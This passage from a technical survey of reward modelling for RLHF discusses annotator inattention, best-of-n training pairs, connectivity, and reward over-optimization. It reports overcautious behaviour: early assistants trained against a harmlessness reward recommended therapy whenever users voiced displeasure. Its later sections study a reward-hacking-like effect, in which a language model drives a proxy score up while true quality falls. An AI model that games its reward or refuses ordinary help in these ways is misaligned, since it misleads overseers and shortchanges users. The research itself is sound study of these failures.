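Here $\Delta$ is the difference an annotator would see after examining everything relevant. The attention multiplier $a$ is how much of that difference affects the annotator's choice, and $\eta$ is any influence unrelated to quality, such as the order of the responses. Setting $a=1$ and $\eta=0$ gives the Bradley-Terry model. The form comes from an economic theory in which people weigh the value of a better decision against the effort of getting information. When a difference takes a lot of effort to check, $a$ is small.

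If two careful answers have a true gap of 0.2, annotators who judge them with full attention prefer the better one 55% of the time. Now suppose one answer is sound and the other is fluent but has a serious factual error. The true gap is 4, but checking the fact is so tedious that attention, $a$, is only 0.05. The product is again 0.2, so annotators again prefer the better answer 55% of the time. More labels only make the 55% estimate more precise, and a reward model trained on them will treat both pairs as near-ties.

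Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some choice of $a$ and $\eta$ reproduces the observed choice rates exactly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar ambiguity with noisy prompts, where doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Inattention also increases the number of labels needed. At a gap of 4, one attentive label can identify the better response with a 5% chance of error. With $a=0.05$, Xing's lower bound rises to 82 labels. A rule that selects pairs with 50-50 verdicts would keep requesting labels on this pair without making the annotators any more likely to check the fact.

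Mixing well-examined and poorly examined pairs can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's flaw is easy to see next to B. The majority is right on every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A because B's frequent wins over C raise its score too much.

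### What judging bars says about judging text

In the bar-judging experiment that Xing reanalysed, a single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was to the target angle. Response time revealed more, but only 0.035 bits per choice. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference between them was largest.

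The effect of one step of true gap on the log-odds of a choice also varied between people, from 0.45 for the least sensitive to 2.70 for the most sensitive. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of true gap. People may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so this doesn't prove that looking changes the choice.

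The bar task is good evidence that people's sensitivity varies a lot. It is much weaker evidence for hidden differences, because everything relevant was on the screen. Text can contain errors that an annotator misses entirely. An annotator who skims past a false claim may decide quickly, and a developer who had learned from the bar task that quick choices mean wide gaps between the options would misread the label. Reading time also depends on length, and unlike people matching angles, annotators may disagree about what "better" means.

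### Comparing answers to different prompts

If close pairs produce unreliable labels, one remedy is to look for pairs with wider gaps in quality, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that the chance of a correct label rises from one half towards one as the gap widens. In their worked example, rewards for one prompt follow a bell curve, and they calculate annotators' accuracy by multiplying the reward gap by a sensitivity and applying the logistic function. Annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly when the sensitivity times the spread of the rewards is 1, and 84.3% when it is about 3.2.

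A developer can widen the gaps without better samples by comparing responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax explanation. Some prompts get better answers than others, which increases the average gap. Sun and colleagues prove that annotators label these comparisons at least as accurately on average as comparisons within one prompt, provided that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked curve of the same basic shape and that accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate. The result also holds for asymmetric pools, such as eight bad responses and two good ones, because by Pólya's criterion, a classical result in probability theory, the condition on accuracy is enough whatever the distribution of rewards.

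Experiments tested the idea with six language models and two Anthropic datasets, using existing reward models with added noise as annotators. New reward models trained on 40,000 labels each chose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the original reward model scored the choices. Comparing responses to different prompts gave better results than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to a prompt came from the middle of a ranked set of ten, where same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model. It was smaller when the pair consisted of the best and worst of the ten. Randomly drawn pairs had quality gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs.

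This is good evidence that label noise can be the main obstacle. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons got better at choosing among responses to one prompt, even though part of each label only taught them which prompts get good answers. But the simulated annotators were designed to make fewer errors on wide gaps, and a reward model can always score a poem and a tax explanation on one scale, which people may not be able to do. The same paper also gives a reason to avoid very wide gaps. Its bound on the error in an estimated reward difference has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so the bound loosens as verdicts become one-sided.

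### Noise, predictability and time

Two pairs from the ten-response pool illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the reward model gives even odds that the response worth 5 is better than the one worth 4. A label on that pair is right 73% of the time and provides 0.16 of the one bit needed to settle the question. A label comparing the response worth 4 with a bad one is right 98% of the time, but the information it provides depends on the reward model's existing confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the information is the entropy of the model's predicted verdict minus the entropy due to annotator noise.

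| Reward model's confidence that 4 beats a bad response | Bits from one label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.22 |
| 97% | 0.14 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

Labelling the close pair becomes more useful only when the reward model can predict the lopsided pair's label with about 97% confidence. If the developer cares about the expected reward of the response picked from each pair, that threshold falls to about 92%. Meta's helpfulness model matched only 81% of "significantly better" labels, so lopsided pairs may stay worth labelling for longer than one would expect from how obvious they look.

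Close pairs might also take longer to judge because people deliberate over them. In the bar task, ties took 57% longer than the widest gaps. For text, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long responses to a hard prompt, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. It gives no separate times for close and lopsided pairs. Annotators probably spent most of that time reading, which takes about as long however close the pair is, so close pairs of long texts likely take well under 57% longer. Even if they did take 57% longer, the crossover in bits would move only from about 97% to about 98%.

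## Best-of-n pairs as training data for reward models

A developer who wants reliable labels without paying annotators can sample many responses to each prompt and keep only the best and worst. With 64 samples, these two usually differ enough for even a mediocre judge to rank them correctly. But the resulting data contain almost no comparisons between two good responses.

### West-of-N

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used best-versus-worst pairs to improve reward models. They trained a preference model on half of a set of human comparisons and sampled 64 responses to each prompt in the other half. They then used the preference model to pick the best and worst response to each prompt in a knockout tournament. Finally, they trained a new reward model on equal numbers of these pairs and the human ones.

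The table shows the results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a single ordinary summary, as measured by a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

| Training data | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human data | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
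| The same, plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only the best-versus-worst pairs improved accuracy. Pace and colleagues attribute the difference to labelling errors. Two random samples are often close in quality, so the preference model mislabels many such pairs and the new reward model learns its mistakes. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often as the number of samples rose. Best-versus-random pairs lowered accuracy but seem to have raised the win rate by 1.8 points, which is barely larger than the standard error with 1,000 test prompts.

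Doubling the human data usually adds about one point of accuracy, while the synthetic pairs added up to 2.3 points. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the human comparisons often concern responses that the language model would rarely write. Another likely reason is that the preference model that labelled the synthetic pairs in the tournament read both responses at once, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. It reached 72.5% on the same test, and the new reward model, which scores one response at a time, got exactly the same figure. Some of the new model's gain therefore probably came from training on more accurate labels, and would have been smaller if an ordinary reward model had labelled the pairs.

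The paper also proves that if the preference model's predicted probabilities are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, then with enough samples a best-versus-worst label is correct at least $1-2\varepsilon$ of the time. For an error of 0.05, that is at least 90%. But the error limit has to hold for every possible pair, and a tournament among many samples selects the pairs on which the preference model is most confident, including those where it is confidently wrong. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples.

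### The reward that best-of-n pairs imply

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the supply of pairs is unlimited. One can then work out exactly what a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn. The starting point is a theorem from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If a dataset draws its chosen responses from one distribution, $p_+$, and its rejected responses independently from another, $p_-$, the Bradley-Terry model fits it perfectly with the reward

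$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

plus any constant. To see why, take two responses $y$ and $y'$. They appear with $y$ as the chosen one in proportion to $p_+(y)\,p_-(y')$, and with $y'$ as the chosen one in proportion to $p_+(y')\,p_-(y)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that $y$ wins, and the log of those odds is the reward difference.

Suppose the chosen response is the best of $n$ samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample from the same language model. Let $F(y)$ be the quantile of a response $y$, the share of the model's responses to that prompt that are no better than $y$. A response is the best of $n$ only if none of the other $n-1$ samples is better, which has probability $F(y)^{n-1}$. When each individual response is rare, best-of-$n$ sampling therefore multiplies the probability of a response by $n\,F(y)^{n-1}$, and the implied reward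 is $(n-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant.

If some responses are common, the formula gets messier, but the margin between two responses still has a simple leading term:

$$r_n(y)-r_n(y') = n\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')} + B_n.$$

The remainder $B_n$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the margin grows linearly with $n$, at a rate set by the log ratio of the two quantiles. A better response always has a higher quantile, so the implied reward ranks responses in the correct order.

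The implied margin between two responses depends on their true rewards only through the share of responses that lies below each of them. If those shares stay the same, the margin is the same whether one response is slightly better than the other or much better.

This reward is also closely related to best-of-$n$ sampling itself. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-$n$ is essentially what reinforcement learning produces after a particular order-preserving change to the reward. The penalised solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so with $\beta=1$, a reward of $(n-1)\log F$ gives back best-of-$n$ exactly. With $\beta=0.1$ and $n=16$, the same reward would make the language model behave as if it were picking the best of 151 samples.

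Developers usually take both responses in a pair from the same candidate pool. The best response in a pool never loses to another member of it, so the verdicts never conflict and nothing in the data keeps the margins finite. If the rejected response is drawn separately, some verdicts conflict, because a fresh sample beats the best of $n$ about once in $n+1$ tries, or 6% of the time at $n=16$.

The two versions converge as $n$ grows if the reward model's scores can't exceed some fixed limit. The average squared difference between their margins shrinks at least as fast as $1/(n-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs, and exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs. This result has limited use because the margins in the formula grow with $n$ and eventually exceed any fixed limit.

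### Between mass

At $n=16$, the leading term gives very different margins to pairs that might look equally important to a developer.

| Quantiles of the two responses | Share of responses between them | Implied margin at $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.40 | 55% | 13.8 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 0.995 and 0.985 | 1% | 0.16 |

The middle column is the between mass, the share of the model's responses that are better than one member of the pair and worse than the other. For responses near the top, the implied margin is roughly $n$ times the between mass. If a model writes good responses only 2% of the time, the between mass of any two good responses is at most 2%. At quantiles of 0.995 and 0.985, the better response would win 54% of the time in the training data, which is close to chance. Raising the margin for this pair to 1.8 would take about 176 samples per prompt.

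The implied margin also depends on where the two responses fall in the distribution, because the logarithm is steepest near zero. Responses at quantiles of 0.15 and 0.05 have 10% of the output between them too, but their implied margin is 17.6, nearly ten times the margin for responses at 0.95 and 0.85.

The pool of ten responses with eight bad ones shows how far this can distort the reward. We assume that the language model can write only these ten responses, each with equal probability, and that the bad ones differ slightly, so there are no ties. At $n=16$, the exact formula, including the remainder, gives these margins.

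| Pair | Quality gap | Implied margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 against the best of the bad responses | about 4 | 1.8 |
| Best against worst of the bad responses | about 0 | 33 |

Most of the reward's range covers unimportant differences among bad responses, while the step from bad to good gets almost the same margin as the step from good to slightly better. A real reward model wouldn't learn a margin of 33, because its training data would almost never include comparisons between two of the worst responses. Still, the example shows that a large implied margin doesn't mean a large quality gap.

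If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate pool, the implied reward becomes $(n-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, which is steep at both ends, and the leading term for quantiles of 0.95 and 0.85 rises from 1.8 to 19.4. In theory, this solves the problem of small margins between good responses. But a response from the top 15% is the worst of 16 less than once in ten trillion pools, so no dataset would contain direct evidence for that margin, and the reward model could only learn it by generalising from other comparisons.

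Why would larger implied margins help? A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem with 16 possible responses per prompt and a known true reward. They replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps, and generated new comparisons from those. Networks trained on the evenly spaced scores ranked responses more accurately, especially when data were scarce, and improved most on the closest pairs. (This is a different effect from the growth of margins during training.)

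### Connectivity

Large $n$ also has a cost, since it leaves fewer distinct comparisons in the data. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two reward functions, $f$ and $g$, and let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the margins they give to a pair. In the version that suits an arbitrary set of test pairs, connectivity is

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

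Connectivity is low if two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. Training then can't determine which one is right. When every response has its own score, connectivity is a standard measure of how well connected the network of comparisons is. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of feature differences, so it reflects the direction in feature space that the training pairs cover worst.

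As $n$ grows, the best-versus-random network becomes a star, with every other response linked to the best one, while the best-versus-worst network shrinks to a single link between the best and worst responses. The table shows this effect for a language model that writes good responses 20% of the time, when both responses in each pair are drawn from the same pool.

| Samples per prompt | Pairing rule | Both good | One good, one bad | Both bad |
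|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | Best versus random | 7% | 52% | 41% |
| 4 | Best versus worst | 0.2% | 59% | 41% |
| 16 | Best versus random | 15% | 82% | 3% |
| 16 | Best versus worst | almost 0% | 97% | 3% |

Best-versus-random sampling with a large pool produces more comparisons between two good responses than labelling random pairs does. Nearly all the comparisons it loses are between two bad responses. Best-versus-worst sampling loses comparisons between two good responses as well.

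If the test pairs are random, training on best-of-$n$ responses paired with independent random ones keeps connectivity at no less than half its value for random training pairs, no matter how large $n$ gets. This follows because the average squared difference between two independent random quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference of their means. If $V$ is the variance of $f-g$ across ordinary responses, two random responses give $2V$. A best-of-$n$ response paired with a random one gives at least $V$, because the random one alone contributes that much. Best-versus-worst pairs have no such lower bound, since two reward functions can agree on the extremes and disagree about everything in between.

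A developer who has a full ranking can draw more than one pair from it. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, had annotators rank five responses from role-playing chatbots, and describe three ways to turn the ranking into pairs. Comparing only neighbours gives four pairs and, in their view, weak supervision on large quality gaps. Comparing the best and the worst with every other response gives seven pairs with clear verdicts but neglects differences among the middle three. Using all ten pairs covers every difference but adds some redundancy and takes more computation. All three methods include all five responses, while a single best-versus-worst pair leaves out three.

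There is some evidence that connectivity matters for real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a strong reward model. Models trained on two safety-heavy datasets, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF, had large predicted margins but low connectivity to the test pairs, and reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on SHP had smaller margins but much higher connectivity, and reached 78.4%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs did best, at 82.2%, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity.

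Four datasets are too few to establish much, though. UltraFeedback had an obvious advantage on its own test, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than Anthropic's data despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. In the synthetic problem, where Pukdee and colleagues could vary the rejected responses, both very easy and very hard ones lowered connectivity. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee that it would be good.

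### How many samples per prompt

An accuracy bound combines the two effects. For any threshold on the log ratio of quantiles, the reward model will, with high probability, correctly rank at least as many test pairs as exceed that threshold (apart from a small correction), minus an error term. The error term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows and is inversely proportional to connectivity and to the square of $n$ times the threshold. A larger $n$ therefore reduces the error by widening the margin but increases it by lowering connectivity.

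The bound suggests a direction, but a developer can't use it to choose a specific $n$. Its error term contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the reward model's possible scores, and a larger $n$ requires a wider range. The advice drawn from the bound is to use a large $n$ when preference labels are scarce, and a small $n$ with more pairs when labels are cheap.

Experiments on the synthetic problem with 16 responses fit this advice. With few training pairs, larger $n$ gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more, $n=2$ did at least as well as any larger value, and with 131,072 it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $n=8$.

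One-sided verdicts are probably a bigger cause of that reversal than reduced connectivity, which is the official explanation. The definition of connectivity ignores how one-sided the verdicts are, and connectivity could fall only by about half because these pairs used an independent random response as the rejected one. At $n=8$, the chosen response comes from the bottom half of the ranking once in 256 pairs, compared with once in four at $n=2$. Bad responses therefore lose almost every time, so the reward model learns little about their order, yet almost a quarter of the test pairs compare two responses from the bottom half. A developer who only cares about the best responses would lose much less by using a large $n$ than this test suggests.

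The same comparison on real text showed no reversal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a Skywork reward model judged them. The new reward model trained on these pairs was a single trainable layer on top of a frozen Llama model. With few pairs, larger $n$ was better, and best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random ones. With many pairs, the two ways of choosing pairs performed about equally well, and small $n$ caught up with large $n$ without overtaking it. Responses from three other language models gave broadly the same pattern, though the results were noisier with few pairs.

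This contrasts with *West-of-N*, where best-versus-random pairs made accuracy worse, probably because of the judge. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the same judge labelled the training and test pairs, so its labels were correct by definition. The preference model that Pace and colleagues used could be wrong by the standard of their human test labels, and was more likely to be wrong when the random response was nearly as good as the best. They used many samples to avoid mislabelled pairs, but the margin calculation doesn't account for mislabelling.

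In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 pairs at $n=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $n=2$. Whether this is a fourfold reduction in labels depends on what counts as a label.

| | $n=2$ | $n=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Responses to generate | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Pairwise verdicts needed to find the best responses | 8,192 | 30,720 |

A knockout tournament among 16 responses has four rounds but 15 matches, so an annotator who compares two responses at a time has to make 15 comparisons to produce one training pair. This requires twice the generation and almost four times the labelling of four ordinary comparisons. Using $n=16$ therefore saves labour only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 in less time than four ordinary comparisons take. That is plausible for images, which people can scan at a glance, but not for long texts, which they have to read.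 A developer who runs a tournament would also waste data by training on only one pair and discarding the other comparisons.

When a model is the judge, verdicts are easy to collect, and the advice itself then favours small $n$. The case for large $n$ is therefore strongest when good prompts are scarce, or when the judge makes many errors on close pairs, as in *West-of-N*, rather than whenever labels are scarce.

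### Reshaping the pool

Raising $n$ increases all the implied margins. Changing which responses the language model produces can increase specific margins, since a margin grows when more responses fall between the two being compared. If that is right, a developer should fill the pool with responses from the quality range that the reward model will score.

A set of experiments tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs per dataset, each drawn from four responses. A filter targeted responses in one band of quality, 30 percentile points wide, and either raised their share of the pool from 30% to about 68% or cut it to about 8%. The band had five possible positions, which gave ten filtered pools for each of three datasets. Every result is an average over ten runs.

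For safety, the prediction was that a pool needs many mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding responses from the lowest band improved accuracy most clearly, removing them lowered it, and adding responses from the highest band lowered it substantially. These results fit the prediction reasonably well, except that the prediction was about responses that are flawed but not dangerous, while the filter selected the lowest-scoring 30%. The two groups are the same only if the language model rarely writes anything dangerous.

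On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, removing responses from the middle band of the pool raised accuracy, and adding responses from the top band lowered it. This appears to contradict the prediction that the pool should contain many nearly correct solutions, since the hard part is telling a plausible wrong answer from a right one. The result arose because the pool was already strong. Its scores clustered around 25, while in the test pairs the rejected answers averaged about 15 and the chosen ones about 25. The middle of the pool was therefore at the upper end of the range that mattered, and removing responses from it left a larger share of lower-scoring ones.

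That explanation is consistent with the theory, but it depends on looking up the scores. Someone given only the verbal prediction would more likely have added responses to the middle band than removed them. The test also kept only pairs in which the right answer scored at least 2 points higher, because the judge often scored wrong answers above right ones. This excluded the most convincing wrong answers, the ones the prediction was about.

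The explanation for the general-purpose result seems largely fitted after the fact. The prediction for UltraFeedback was that the pool should spread its responses across the middle and upper range of quality. Adding responses from bands centred on the 30th, 50th and 85th percentiles lowered accuracy, and removing responses from the same region raised it. This could support spreading responses out rather than concentrating them, but one could equally have predicted that removing responses from the range that matters would lower accuracy by reducing the between mass there. The scores of the best and worst pools do little to settle this, since the worst was only slightly more concentrated than the best.

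Because each dataset had ten pools and the prediction was stated in words, some pattern in the results was likely to fit it. The formula allows a stricter test. Before any training, one could calculate the average log ratio of quantiles for the test pairs under each reshaped pool and rank the ten pools by it, then check after training whether accuracy follows the same order.

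## What reward errors among the best responses cost

Reward models are usually tested for accuracy on held-out pairs, with every pair counted equally. Training a language model against the reward model gives more weight to high-scoring responses, because the language model learns to write more of whatever scores highest. Its output therefore moves towards the upper tail, the small share of the starting model's possible responses that are its best. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward that is accurate on average can still fail as a training target, because optimization favors responses whose scores are too high.

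If the starting model writes each of the ten responses in the earlier pool equally often, 80% of its output is bad. With an accurate reward and $\beta=1$, the penalised solution multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(r)$ and rescales. The response worth 5 then makes up 70% of the output, the response worth 4 makes up 26%, and the eight bad ones make up 4% in total. The average reward is 4.6.

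If the reward model puts the bad responses in the wrong order, this average hardly changes. If it swaps the scores of the two good responses, the average falls to 4.1. If it gives one bad response a 5 and the best response a 0, the average falls to 1.1. The error that lowers the average most involves a bad response that the reward model has ranked at the top.

### When the score rises and quality falls

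Over-optimization means training against an imperfect reward so far that its score rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used each proxy either to pick the best of $n$ samples or as the reward in reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

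The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score followed $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d=a/b$. The team chose the formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

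Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons of ordinary responses in which longer answers won may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores would not necessarily produce such a fall. If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and both follow bell curves, some responses score highly because of lucky errors, but the true reward still rises on average with the proxy score.

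Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A penalty on divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made the setup more realistic by flipping 25% of the labels. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores. This removed over-optimization in best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 samples, and in reinforcement learning when they added a small divergence penalty. Five models seldom overrate the same response by accident, but they would share any error caused by a gap in their training data.

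### Anthropic's high-scoring pairs

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported that their reward models became less accurate on Anthropic's data when both responses in a test pair scored above a threshold, and that accuracy kept falling as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Collecting more comparisons between good responses would ease the shortage of data but would not make judgments of close pairs less noisy.

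The harmlessness data had a more serious version of the problem. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, continued the conversation from the more harmful of two responses. The comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid, but after the first turn they contained hardly any examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Early language models trained against this reward model recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues judged these models over-optimized for harmlessness. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

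Some errors among the highest-scored responses came from bad responses that looked good. In three pairs from a separate set of test comparisons, the reward model gave a much higher score to a polished but misleading answer than to a better one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the worst of these misleading answers, so it was unlike the model-written text in the training data.

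To fill the gap, Bai and colleagues trained the best language model they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing data and retrained both the reward model and the language model from scratch. They repeated this process roughly weekly for about five weeks. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices less accurately as the responses improved, with 74% accuracy on comparisons from the original model, 70% on those involving best-of-$n$ samples (usually with $n=16$) and 67% on those from the newer models.

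A controlled trial tested whether the newer comparisons were more useful. One language model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from the same number, split evenly among the three sources, with identical training settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model's responses. The amount of data can't explain this preference. The better responses in the newer comparisons might explain it, but so might the fact that they came from models more like the one the reward model would have to score.

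Simulations also support collecting fresh comparisons, though the benefit has limits. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, collecting new comparisons on 1,000 prompts each round. In the first round, gold scores turned negative once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, they stayed positive at the same distance, even when the reward model trained on no more comparisons than in the first round. Fresh data therefore helped even when the amount of training data stayed the same, although pooling the data from all rounds worked best. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four.

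Gao and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern. Their gold-score curve for reinforcement learning is $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the distance. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of that distance, retraining the reward model between rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, and the fourth adds only $0.29\,bd$.

### The upper-tail theorem

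These experiments vary many things at once. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of where the errors occur. It defines a response's true reward as its quantile among the starting model's responses to the same prompt, so those responses' true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function $f$ turns each true reward into a proxy reward. It can reorder responses in any way, but the proxy rewards must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

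Training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(f(r^*)/\beta)$. Since the proxy rewards have the same spread whatever $f$ is, the divergence from the starting model depends only on $\beta$. The trained model's win rate against the starting model, which here equals its average true reward, is

$$\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\,du.$$

Here $u$ is a proxy reward, $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of the response with that proxy reward, and the fraction is the weight that training gives the response. The weight grows exponentially with $u$. At $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of responses by proxy reward gets $(e^{10}-e^{9})/(e^{10}-1)$, or about 63%, of the total weight. The bottom half gets $(e^5-1)/(e^{10}-1)$, or 0.7%.

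Zhang and colleagues computed win rates for proxy rewards that reverse the order of the best or worst responses and rank the rest correctly. When the order of the best responses was reversed, the win rate looked acceptable near the starting model but collapsed as the model moved further from it. When only the top 10% were ranked correctly, the win rate approached the optimum at moderate divergence, and ranking the top 40% correctly was nearly as good as ranking every response correctly. The table applies their formula at two values of $\beta$, which give roughly the same divergence as best-of-9 and best-of-100 sampling. The last row adds a case in which the best and worst 1% trade places.

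| Error in the proxy | Win rate at $\beta=0.1$ | Win rate at $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Top tenth reversed | 89% | 91% |
| Top half reversed | 60% | 51% |
| Bottom half reversed | 90% | 99% |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 64% | 99% |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 81% | 36% |

Under moderate training pressure ($\beta=0.1$), reversing the order of the top tenth of responses lowers the win rate by only one point, even though those responses carry 63% of the weight. The loss from an error is its weight times its size, and two responses in the top tenth can't differ by more than 0.1. As training against this proxy gets stronger, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls towards 90%. Reversing the bottom nine tenths lowers the win rate by 26 points at $\beta=0.1$, because the proxy swaps the very worst responses with those just below the top tenth, which still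 carry considerable weight.

The swap in the last row leaves 98% of responses correctly scored, yet it does the most damage at $\beta=0.01$. The theorem is therefore a reason to make the proxy accurate among the responses it scores highly, which may include terrible ones. Comparing two excellent responses won't expose a terrible response that scores above both, but comparing the terrible response with a good one will, and an annotator who notices the flaw would find that comparison easy to judge.

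### Uneven rewards and noisy proxies

The theorem assumes that true rewards are evenly spread. This assumption barely affects the win rate, which depends only on how responses rank, but it can matter a lot for average quality. If half of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct and equally good, reordering those correct answers doesn't change average quality. But if one response in a hundred is brilliant and the rest are ordinary, missing the brilliant one lowers average quality far more than the theorem implies.

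The weights also depend on the even spread of proxy rewards, whereas reward-model scores look more like a bell curve. With bell-curve scores and the same divergence as at $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth of responses still gets 63% of the weight, but the bottom half gets 5% instead of 0.7%.

Real reward models respond to length, tone and other features as well as true reward, so two equally good responses can get different scores. This violates the stronger assumption that the proxy depends only on true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the problem by writing the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. It gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward had looked predictive in the training data.

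The exponential weights survive this change. One only has to replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with $Q(u)$, the average true reward of all responses at score quantile $u$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study the same curve for best-of-$n$, where the expected true reward of the selected response is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

At $n=64$, nearly half the weight lies in the top 1% of scores. More samples can lower quality only if $Q$ turns down somewhere, and a downturn confined to the top 1% has little effect until $n$ approaches 100. Checking this part of the curve is called tail calibration. It requires some responses of known quality, since you can't tell from the scores alone which high-scoring responses are good.

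The distribution of errors determines whether $Q$ eventually falls as $n$ grows. Suppose true rewards are bounded and the error is independent of them. If errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising with $n$. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, quality levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from a good response, and quality eventually returns to that of a random response. Assuming independence is optimistic, though. If a reward model is least reliable on bad responses, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-$n$ worse than picking at random, because the bad responses get the most extreme scores. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

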